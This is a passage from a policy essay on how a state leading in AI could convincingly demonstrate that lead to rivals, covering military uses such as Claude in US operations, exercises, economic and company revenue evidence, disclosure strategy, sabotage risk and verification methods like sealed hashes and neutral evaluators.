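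A more famous Ukrainian operation is harder to interpret. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones that it had smuggled into the country in trucks. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost contact with their operators and continued under AI control. But the operation had taken 18 months to plan, and the trucks had brought the drones close to parked aircraft, so it might have done nearly as much damage without AI.

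The same doubt applies to the most striking reports about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US military had used Anthropic's Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Published accounts did not establish what Claude did. The raid also involved more than 150 aircraft, months of spying on Maduro's habits and rehearsals on a replica of his house.

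Suppose an analyst in Beijing thinks such a raid would succeed 85% of the time if AI had made an important contribution and 80% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.06. If she initially thought there was a 20% chance that American AI mattered much in such operations, the raid's spectacular success would raise her estimate to only 21%.

At the end of February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders were using Claude in the campaign to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles, although President Trump had just imposed the federal ban on Anthropic's products. Like the Treasury's later rush to get Mythos, this might mean that officials found the company's models too useful to give up. It could also reflect the time it takes to remove software from working systems, since the ban allowed months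 for a phase-out.

The Washington Post reported that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, and that an AI model helped to suggest and rank targets. That pace is not clear evidence that AI was used. On one day in March 2003, American and allied forces fired some 500 cruise missiles at Iraq and flew about 1,700 sorties, after human planners had spent months preparing. Better evidence would be how quickly the attackers found and struck targets that nobody could have listed in advance, such as missile launchers that moved after the war began. The country that lost the launchers holds most of that information and may not share it.

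### Separating the AI from everything else

As with cyber operations, the settings that give the most convincing evidence of a state's power reveal the least about its AI. Observers of a war see aircraft, explosions and results, but good intelligence, good planning or an incompetent enemy could also explain what they see.

Comparisons with past wars do not isolate AI's contribution. Georgetown's CSET reported in 2024 that about 20 people in a US Army unit using Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, could do work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Part of the difference presumably came from better sensors, faster networks and 20 years of practice.

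A fairer test gives the same people the same problems with and without the system. The US Air Force did this in 2025 in a series of experiments called DASH, in which teams planned responses to simulated battle events. After one round, a general said the software was much faster than the human planners but some of its plans were not fully workable. After a later round, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best system's plans were valid, compared with 48% of plans made by people working alone. A rival would discount these figures because the Air Force chose the problems and graded the answers, but the rival could copy the method.

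In a live exercise, the organisers could move the AI system from one side to the other halfway through. Suppose Blue wins eight of ten battles with the system, then Red gets it and wins seven of the next ten. Blue has won 80% of its battles with the system and 30% without it. If Blue's early wins had come only from having better pilots, it would have kept winning after the switch.

Ten battles with the AI system and ten without are too few to detect a modest effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in win rate from 50% to 70% at the usual standard of statistical significance, the organisers would need about 100 battles with the system and 100 without. For an improvement from 30% to 90%, about a dozen of each would be enough. A state could easily run 200 battles in a simulator but would struggle to run that many with real aircraft, so a live exercise would reveal only a very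 large advantage.

The rival may also suspect that the losing side lost on purpose. Pilots from a neutral country with a respected air force would have less reason to do so, because they would have their own reputation to protect. The rival could judge their skill by how they compared with its own pilots in earlier joint exercises. If the rival supplied the opposing pilots itself, it would expose its tactics, and its pilots might hold back to make the AI look less useful.

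A hidden human could still be controlling a drone. To rule this out, the organisers could let the neutral country change the targets shortly before take-off and jam all radio links afterwards. A drone that still completed its mission would have to be making its own decisions. The test would not cover systems like Claude, which help staff officers at a distance and need those links to do so.

### What can go wrong

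A large exercise may look like the start of an attack. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for launching nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". Some historians doubt that Soviet leaders expected war. But it is reasonable to suspect that an exercise is preparation for an attack, since in February 2022 Russia attacked Ukraine partly with troops it had sent to Belarus for an exercise.

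The sender may also misjudge how others will interpret its exercise. Carter describes the missile tests and live-fire exercises that China held less than 100 miles from Taiwan's shore in 1995 and 1996. China meant to show that it was able and willing to do unacceptable harm, but the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

An exercise with AI could be more alarming than these, because a swarm that can launch within minutes gives the rival little time to find out whether the drones will turn back. The leading state can reduce the danger by announcing the dates, inviting observers and holding the exercise far from the rival's border. These precautions would make the exercise somewhat less intimidating, but it would be almost as strong as evidence of capability.

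The rival will also study whatever it sees. In 1999 Serbian forces, helped by poor American planning, shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft and reportedly gave pieces of the wreck to Russia. An exercise leaves no wreckage of an AI pilot to study, but a rival may see habits it can exploit. In 2022 researchers trained a program to exploit KataGo, a Go-playing AI stronger than any human. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was otherwise a poor player. A strong amateur then learned its method and used it to beat top Go programs.

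The researchers needed huge numbers of practice games against KataGo, whereas a rival watching an exercise would see only a few dozen battles. The leading state could also retrain its AI afterwards far faster than it could redesign an aircraft. The danger of an enemy finding a weakness is greater in a long war, because the enemy meets the same system every day and can capture some of the drones.

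The most common risk is a public failure. In August 2025 Reuters published details and video of US Navy tests off California in which one drone boat stalled and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. Engineers expect such accidents during development, and a rival that knew how many tests had gone well might have given this one little weight. But the video reached more people than any record of the successful tests. As with the bomb that missed its target at Bikini, viewers could see the mistake more easily than what the weapon could do.

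## Economic output that rivals can see

A state that uses AI widely should eventually produce more than it otherwise would, and its rivals can observe this without its cooperation. The extra output can also pay for weapons, so it would be part of how the state turns AI into power as well as evidence that it is doing so.

### Why output is hard to fake and slow to arrive

In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party chief of Liaoning province and later China's premier, told the American ambassador that the province's output figures were "man-made" and that he preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. Foreign analysts can also check a country's official figures against other evidence. Its trading partners publish their own records of what they buy from it, satellites photograph its lights and factories, and foreign customers know what they pay for its goods. In *How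 Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth with night-time lights seen from space and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%.

A government that overstates its economic growth is less likely to be caught if the exaggeration is small. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year. If its government reports 3%, after five years the claimed economy is 5% bigger than the real one, which could pass for measurement error. If it reports 12%, the claimed economy is 60% bigger, and foreigners would notice that the extra goods, electricity and imports did not exist. These checks work less well for text, software and analysis, which are not shipped through ports.

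Economic gains from a new technology can take decades to appear. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth picked up only in the mid-1990s. The economic historian Paul David found that factories gained little from electricity until the 1920s, four decades after the first power stations, partly because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a steam engine. Firms can start using AI quickly, but they may need years to reorganise their work around it.

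### Inputs, company results and national results

Economic evidence of an AI lead falls into three groups. Inputs are the chips, data centres, electricity and money that a country puts into AI. Company results include the laboratories' revenue, their number of users and the share of their code that AI writes. National results are productivity, growth and manufactured goods.

Suppose the sceptical analyst from the earlier examples thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading state has AI able to do much of its skilled office work. With invented probabilities, she might judge the three layers like this:

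| What she sees within five years | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies spend $700 billion a year on data centres | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| A laboratory's revenue grows tenfold in a year | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| National output grows 12% in a year | 50% | 0.5% | 100 | 96% |

National growth would persuade her most, but it is the evidence she is least likely to see. If five years pass without a boom, her belief that the capability is genuine falls only to 11%, because she thinks a genuine capability would fail to produce a boom half the time.

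### Chips, power and spending

Epoch AI's "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026", from September, ranks Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the site could run about 470,000 chips. A rival with satellites could make a similar estimate itself.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). He puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720 billion to $740 billion. The figures come from the companies' own reports and cover some things besides AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

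The spending has become a sacrifice for shareholders. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times article, reports that the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. This is good evidence that the companies' managers believe in AI, but they could be wrong. Higher chip prices also raise spending without adding computing power.

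### What the laboratories earn

Until the autumn of 2026, outsiders knew the laboratories' revenue mostly from leaks and company statements. Many of these gave annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year. On September 29 Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's figure was close to $70 billion. In October OpenAI told investors that it was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report relayed in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes the lower number partly to different accounting treatment. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure had still not risen two months later. An analyst in Beijing relying on the September story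 would have overestimated OpenAI's sales by 40%.

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, according to one unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). OpenAI is a private company and has published no audited accounts that a foreign government could use to check the figure.

The evidence is better for Anthropic, which listed its shares in November. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites the prospectus for revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a prospectus but not of interim quarters. The annual figures are much smaller. *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026) gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386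 million for 2024 and about $4.6 billion for 2025.

Even the unaudited quarterly figures deserve more trust than a press release, because American law lets buyers of shares sue over false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic and its founders sold more than $100 billion of shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so a serious lie could lead to ruinous lawsuits, a risk that few other claims about AI carry.

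Customers in effect test the AI independently. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million over the previous 12 months. Each of them can try Claude on its own work and stop paying if it disappoints, and a government would find it hard to persuade that many firms to pretend it was useful.

Revenue is still a poor measure of capability. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's third-quarter growth, though customers who get the same work for less are better off. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and some of its customers might not pay a price that covered its costs. Chinese companies give away many of their best models, so comparing revenue makes them look further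 behind than they are.

### Research automation

A rival worried about the future will care more about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

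No outsider can check either figure. The share of code written by AI is also easy to raise without achieving more, since an AI that writes ten lines where an engineer would write one will account for most of the code. Revenue per employee, which rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, is harder to inflate, but it shows only that sales grew faster than staff, as they would at a company selling a very popular drug. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% over the same year, so it evidently still had plenty of work for people.

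Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company's core plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would improve the next AI. The prospectus warns that this may cause capabilities to advance faster than safety measures, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Lawyers have good reason to list every risk, because investors may sue over a danger the company left out but will rarely sue over one it exaggerated. This makes the warning weaker evidence than the sales figures in the same prospectus.

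### Adoption, profits and productivity

The share of American firms using AI, measured by the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in "Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future" (August 2026). At that pace, every firm would be using AI in 13 years, although new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate. The share also counts a firm that barely uses AI the same as one that depends on it.

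Fewer firms can show a profit from AI. In "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it had no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

National figures show little that is clearly due to AI. US productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* puts growth over the year to that quarter at 2.1%, slightly below the 2.2% average since late 2019 given in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The bureau also revised second-quarter growth from 1.4% to 2.1%, and a rival would be unwise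 to read much into a figure that can change this much in a few months. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) notes that the release did not explain the increase.

### How long extra growth takes to stand out

Suppose an economy's growth averages 2% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and AI then adds a fixed amount every year. The average of n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n. If nothing had changed, it would come out more than 1.645 standard errors above 2% only 5% of the time. The extra growth stands out at the 5% level once it exceeds that margin, so

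years needed = (1.645 × 1.5 / extra points of growth)².

For one extra point, this gives 6.1 years, which rounds up to seven full years. For ten extra points, it gives less than a month, so the first annual figure is enough.

Seven years is an optimistic estimate, because random bad years would hide the extra point almost half the time. The right-hand column shows how many years it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

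| Extra growth per year | Years until the expected average stands out | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7 | 14 |
| 2 points | 2 | 4 |
| 3 points | 1 | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the old average and spread are known exactly, that growth follows a bell curve, that each year is independent of the last, and that the AI effect arrives all at once. Real economies have booms and slumps that last for years. If the correlation between one year's growth and the next year's is 0.3, the seven years become 11.

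American productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, 0.7 points faster than the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019. If productivity growth varies as much as growth does in the example, the difference would have to reach about 0.95 points to stand out from normal variation after nearly seven years. The period since late 2019 also includes the pandemic, and almost half of it came before ChatGPT.

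### What a rival could reply

A rival can call the AI boom an investment bubble, and many American investors would agree. The Nasdaq index was down more than 11% since early October when Anthropic listed, according to WGCU. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that large technology companies' older businesses are slowing just as they take on record debt to pay for AI.

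But a bubble can form around a technology that works. Investors in British railways lost fortunes in the 1840s, even though the railways kept working. Share prices are also a noisy guide to AI capability. Nvidia's fell after DeepSeek reported a training cost that nobody could verify. Anthropic's valuation swung far more than Claude changed. Would-be buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and as little as $1.1 trillion a month later, according to The Paypers. On its first day of trading, it briefly passed $2 trillion and closed at about $1.3 trillion.

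The rival could also claim that Washington manipulates its statistics. President Trump made this easier to argue in August 2025, when he fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. The accusation would be hard to disprove if the United States reported one extra percentage point of growth, but the rival's own customs data would show whether ten extra points were real.

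The most reasonable reply is that something else caused the growth, such as cheap energy, tax cuts or recovery from a recession. Building data centres also counts as output, even if the AI they run is poor. According to the Financial Times, the four largest spenders invested $94 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. American output is roughly $8 trillion a quarter, so this increase alone could add about one percentage point to growth, minus what the companies spent on imported chips and foreign sites.

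To separate the causes, the analyst could compare industries that use AI heavily with those that hardly use it. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.3% in manufacturing and 3.6% in business as a whole. She would expect such a gap if AI were mainly helping office workers, but one quarter is slight evidence because American manufacturing productivity had been weak for more than a decade.

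### Competing on adoption

Many Chinese officials and companies may not agree that the goal is to have the best model. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on the industry and Beijing's policies have pushed Chinese developers to compete in other ways. In August 2025 the Chinese government set targets of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China also has a huge industrial base. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, more than in the rest of the world combined.

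Growth depends on how widely a country uses AI as well as how good its AI is. Suppose the leading state's AI would add ten percentage points to growth if every firm used it fully, but only 20% do, so the state gains two points. If the rival's weaker AI would add six points and half its firms use it fully, the rival gains three. Each government could then conclude from the same figures that it was ahead.

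The political scientist Jeffrey Ding supports this view with historical evidence in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the United States overtook Britain because it spread new machinery through its whole economy, and that inventing the machinery first mattered less. A government that agreed with him would be less impressed by an American lead at the frontier. But Ding has also argued that China is worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so the robots and official targets may make its position look stronger than it is.

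Manufactured goods are unusually persuasive because a rival can buy one and take it apart. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, had an electric car made by the Chinese company Xiaomi flown from Shanghai to Chicago. In October 2024 he said that he had been driving it for six months and did not want to give it up. The car was little evidence of China's AI capabilities, but it improved the reputation of Chinese industry more than another production statistic would have. If an American lead in AI mostly produced better software and legal advice, Beijing would have no comparable product to take apart.

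### Output and military power

A richer state can afford more weapons and can replace its losses for longer. But the extra output has to be in industries that can supply a war, such as shipbuilding. US naval intelligence has estimated that China's shipbuilding capacity is more than 200 times that of the United States. If AI doubled the productivity of American lawyers and programmers, tax revenue would rise long before the country could build more ships.

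A rival may also accept that the other state has a stronger economy and fight anyway. In 1941 the American economy was about five times the size of Japan's, and Japanese leaders knew that it was far larger. A government institute in Tokyo simulated a war with the United States that summer and predicted defeat. General Tojo Hideki, who became prime minister in October, replied that wars do not always go according to plan. Japan attacked in December, hoping that early victories would persuade the Americans to settle before their greater industrial output decided the war.

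China's best models trail American ones by months, while one extra percentage point of growth takes about seven years to stand out. By then the rival would probably have better AI than whatever caused the growth. A state that wanted concessions sooner could point to spending and company results, but these leave too much doubt about what its AI can do. Ten extra percentage points would persuade rivals quickly, but no government can time that much growth to coincide with a summit.

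A boom would also give the rival time to worry about how much stronger the leader will become. Before 1914, German generals watched Russia's economy grow and its railways spread towards their border, and calculated that Russia would be too strong to beat by about 1917. Some concluded that if war was coming, it should come soon. Russia had convinced them of its growing strength without trying to, but it had no way to stop them from acting before it grew stronger.

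## Deciding how much to show, to whom, and with what checks

Officials in a state that leads in AI can start by asking whether they want a rival to know about their lead at all, because much of what their models can do stays hidden until somebody demonstrates it. Russia had less choice before 1914, since it could not hide its railways from the German generals who studied them.

### Whether to reveal anything

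In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) studied capabilities that depend on a rival not knowing about them, such as a secret way into the rival's network. They found that a state's choice to reveal or conceal such a capability depends on how unique it is and how well the rival could respond. Revealing it is least risky when the state could replace it and the rival would struggle to counter it.

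*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes two extreme cases, one in which the United States concealed a capability and one in which it revealed one. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear forces. It kept the programme secret because the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about it. Disclosure risked less in this case because the intercepts, though useful, were hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change in how they communicated.

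AI capabilities can be sorted in the same way:

| | Rival could counter it quickly | Rival could counter it only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| State has no substitute | Conceal: the only access to a command network | Uncertain: a way to break a code that takes years to replace |
| State has substitutes | Uncertain: one software flaw among hundreds | Reveal: a general skill at finding flaws in new code |

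Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines, which Long summarised in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021). In the 1960s the US Navy could find and follow these submarines. Officials kept this ability secret because it gave Washington a warning of major war that it could hardly get elsewhere, and because they thought the Soviets could soon make their submarines harder to find. John Walker, a spy in the Navy, revealed the ability to the Soviets, who then built longer-range missiles so that their submarines could stay near home under protection.

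By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of the ability, and its officials believed the Soviets would have real trouble building quiet submarines even if they knew a lot about American methods. Admirals began to discuss the subject openly in Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military industry and convince them it was too high to climb.

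Long thinks the disclosure was fairly effective, but he is judging his own case study, and Moscow may have learned little from the testimony that it did not already suspect. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst could have inferred from official statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were American targets. The newest Soviet submarines of the 1980s were also relatively quiet, so American officials may have been overconfident. The case is better evidence of how a government decides what to reveal than of the effects of disclosure.

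Two critics replied to Green and Long's article, and their reply was published with a response as *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020). Diffusion here means the spread of the technology itself. A rival that learns of a capability can copy it as well as defend against it, and other countries may copy it too. Green and Long's framework can account for part of this objection if copying counts as one of the rival's possible responses. But the framework covers one rival at a time, and an AI technique that Beijing copies might reach a dozen other governments through an open-weight model.

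Mahnken suggests five criteria: how much the capability matters to the rival, how the rival's bureaucracy will react, how fast it can develop a countermeasure, how much effort that will take, and how quickly the revealing state can take its next step. The last criterion favours a leader in AI, because a state whose companies release a better model every few months gives up little by showing the current one. Mahnken also recommends getting some final value from capabilities that are becoming less useful, so the state could show a model it is about to replace.

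He also suggests hinting at capabilities that may not exist. This seems unwise for a state with a real lead, because being caught could weaken its rivals' belief in that lead. By his account, the Pentagon dropped its plan to fake missile interceptions partly because discovery would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technological superiority.

Concealing a capability also has drawbacks. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, points out that a weapon may perform badly if its operators never practise with it in realistic conditions. He also argues that a state can show what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long think that the United States did this with stealth in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that it worked while feeding them misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth. Much of this account relies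 on the word of a man who helped run the deception. For AI, the equivalent would be to show a model's results but keep its training method secret.

### In a crisis or before one

Long doubts that revealing a secret capability in a crisis achieves much. The rival may back down, repair the weaknesses it has just learned about, and raise the same dispute again two years later. The state would need to secure something lasting before then, such as a signed border settlement. He thinks peacetime is usually a better time to reveal a capability, because the disclosure can influence what the rival builds.

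*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, uses a formal model of crisis bargaining to find three reasons for a state to reveal a weapon. A much stronger state can reveal one as a substitute for military pressure, provided the rival notices it and recalculates the balance of power. A state facing an equally strong rival that is taking reckless risks can reveal one to make the rival reconsider, though this requires good intelligence about the rival's leaders. A state whose forces have done badly in another war can reveal one to compensate for the damage to its reputation.

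The model shows when revealing would be rational if its assumptions hold, but not how often real governments have backed down. Its first reason seems the most relevant to a state that leads in AI. Long's objection is also weaker for AI than for submarines, because a capability saved for a crisis two years from now may be out of date by then.

### Imitators and saboteurs

Once a rival's researchers know that something is possible, they can work on it with less fear of a dead end. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible methods, only one of which works, and each takes two months to try. If it tries them in random order, it will need 5.5 attempts on average, or 11 months. If a demonstration lets it rule out six of the ten, the average falls to 2.5 attempts, or five months.

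Something like this may have happened with reasoning models. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning but disclosed that the model performed better with more reinforcement learning and more computing time to answer. DeepSeek released R1 four months later. DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea, so it is hard to say how many months the announcement saved it. To give away less, a state can show answers without the intermediate reasoning and leave out charts of how performance grows with computing power.

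A convincing display might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals will sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The sabotage could range from covertly degrading a training run to bombing a data centre. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did.

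On their theory, a leader that proved it had a large and growing advantage would give its rival a reason to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that the rival could not see the leader's progress clearly enough to know when to strike. Chips and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because it can also come from better algorithms. A breakthrough may come too quickly for spies to report, or in any one of many scattered laboratories. An agent sent to monitor a rival's progress could also steal its methods.

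A rival with such poor information could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage a harmless cloud-computing project. A demonstration would reduce the first danger but might increase the second, because officials with little other evidence may read too much into it. According to the article, a state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress. If the rival assumes that all states do this, it may conclude that a state willing to show so much must be hiding something stronger.

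Patell and Guest (2026) report in *Demonstrating Restraint* that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is, and they place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Some of the feared weapons may also be far off. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a "transparent ocean" in which nuclear submarines could no longer hide. But Sanchez (2026) finds in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* that AI analysis of passive sonar is the only technology in that debate that would improve detection. He expects gradual improvement and thinks a threat to the submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

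The leading state can reduce the risk by choosing what it shows. Having its AI break into a test network shows what the AI can do now, whereas a film of AI agents designing their successors would suggest to the rival that it was running out of time. The state should also protect its data centres and model files before it advertises them. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of AI as their top priority. Two of the firms involved sell AI security products, though this recommendation is addressed to governments.

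### Pairing strength with reassurance

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, which they call trampling. A rival's fear of trampling depends on how likely it thinks it is that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would then use it to trample. Suppose the rival puts these chances at 40%, 50% and 30%, for a combined risk of 6%. If a display of the US lead raises the first two to 80% and 90%, the combined risk rises to about 22%. To bring it back to 6%, the United States would have to persuade the rival that the third chance was only about 8%.

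A more convincing demonstration therefore needs more reassurance. This fits Patell and Guest's conclusion that restraint is hardest to promise credibly when the rival is certain that the United States will have the capability. A state that wants both to impress and to reassure a rival might do best to leave it with some doubt about the state's capability.

Patell and Guest identify two problems with promises of restraint. A penalty that looks severe today might look trivial to a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful. And intentions can change, because a new president may want different things or power may change the current one. Public promises are also weaker than usual, since American voters might not punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if the United States benefited.

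They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. They discuss writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour, and hardware that would prevent AIs from having certain capabilities. The rival would need to check that these limits existed and could not be removed, which might be harder than checking the original demonstration.

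In the meantime, the leading state can avoid making the problem worse by keeping every display away from nuclear forces and by asking for something the rival could grant without becoming weaker, such as a mutual ban on AI intrusions into nuclear command systems. Demanding that the rival close its AI laboratories would confirm the rival's worst fears.

### Whom to tell, and through which channel

Yarhi-Milo's research on selective attention suggests that a national leader, an intelligence service and a technical institute need different evidence. Non-experts give more weight to appearances. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the American ships kept better missiles inside their hulls.

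A leader who has seen only the demonstration will probably ask the specialists about it later, and they may resent having been bypassed. It would be safer to let the specialists run their tests first, then give the leader a short version that the specialists can confirm. If the specialists have reasons to hide the result, the state can send a written summary to the leader's office at the same time.

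The rival may not care whether a company or a ministry gives the demonstration. Patell and Guest quote research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as an extension of American state power. An American official who wants to send a careful private message therefore has to find out what the companies plan to announce that week.

A public display reaches allies, investors and undecided governments as well as the rival. Holmes thinks this matters a great deal because countries tend to side with likely winners. But publicity also makes conceding humiliating for the rival and gives its officials a reason to ridicule whatever they saw. A state that wants a concession would probably do best to show its evidence privately and then make a bland public statement. Jensen and colleagues add that the leading state's officials need to know how the rival gathers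 and assesses intelligence, or the rival may never notice the display.

In September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions"). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, "China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation"). The different names suggest that Beijing was happy to talk about AI without fully adopting the American description of what was at stake.

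An incident channel would be useful for telling the other side in advance that a test is not an attack. It would be a poor place to make threats, because officials who came to expect them there might hesitate to use the channel in an emergency. The dialogue could be a good place to agree on rules for a joint test, but Beijing might well first demand what Yuyuantantian demanded in August, proof that American companies were under the same safety rules.

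### Four checks, and what each gives away

Letting the rival choose the tasks prevents the leading state from doing most kinds of preparation, as in the earlier test with 20 random problems. However, the rival also learns where the AI fails and how long it takes. The choice of tasks also reveals information about the rival. If a defence ministry asks an AI to find flaws in a particular type of radio, the other side learns that the ministry uses that radio or worries about it. Drawing tasks at random from a pool that both sides have approved protects the rival from this.

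A sealed prediction proves that a state knew something by a certain date. The state runs a document through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. When it later releases the document, anyone can run the function again and compare the result with the published string. Changing one letter would change the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document that produces the same string. The state should add a long random number to the document before hashing it, or a rival could discover a short prediction by hashing guesses until one matched.

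Rivals learn almost nothing from a sealed document until the state opens it, but the state could seal many and open only the one whose predictions came true. For ten yes-or-no questions, 1,024 sealed documents would cover every possible set of answers. The state therefore has to say in advance how many documents it has sealed and what each one is about.

Sealing is especially useful for measuring a lead in time. Suppose the leading state seals its solutions to 20 named open problems in January. If the rival's best model solves three of them in August, the state can open those three and show that it was at least seven months ahead on them. The seal does not prove that an AI found the solutions, and the rival may have had a secret model that solved them in March.

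A neutral evaluator can run the tests, count the failures and publish a score without handing the model to the rival. How much this proves depends on whether the rival trusts the evaluator. The test on the sceptical analyst's own network raised her belief from 20% to 88%. Suppose a neutral institute runs it instead, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that the leading state has bribed or hacked the institute. The chance of a false pass rises from 3% to about 13%, and her belief reaches only 64%. The leading state also takes a risk, because the institute's staff will see the model's answers and the rival may have recruited one of them.

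UK AISI has more experience of such tests than most institutes, but Beijing is unlikely to regard it as neutral because Britain is a close American ally. Two institutes that distrust each other, one from a country friendly to the United States and one from a country friendly to China, might be more persuasive than a single institute that claims to be neutral.

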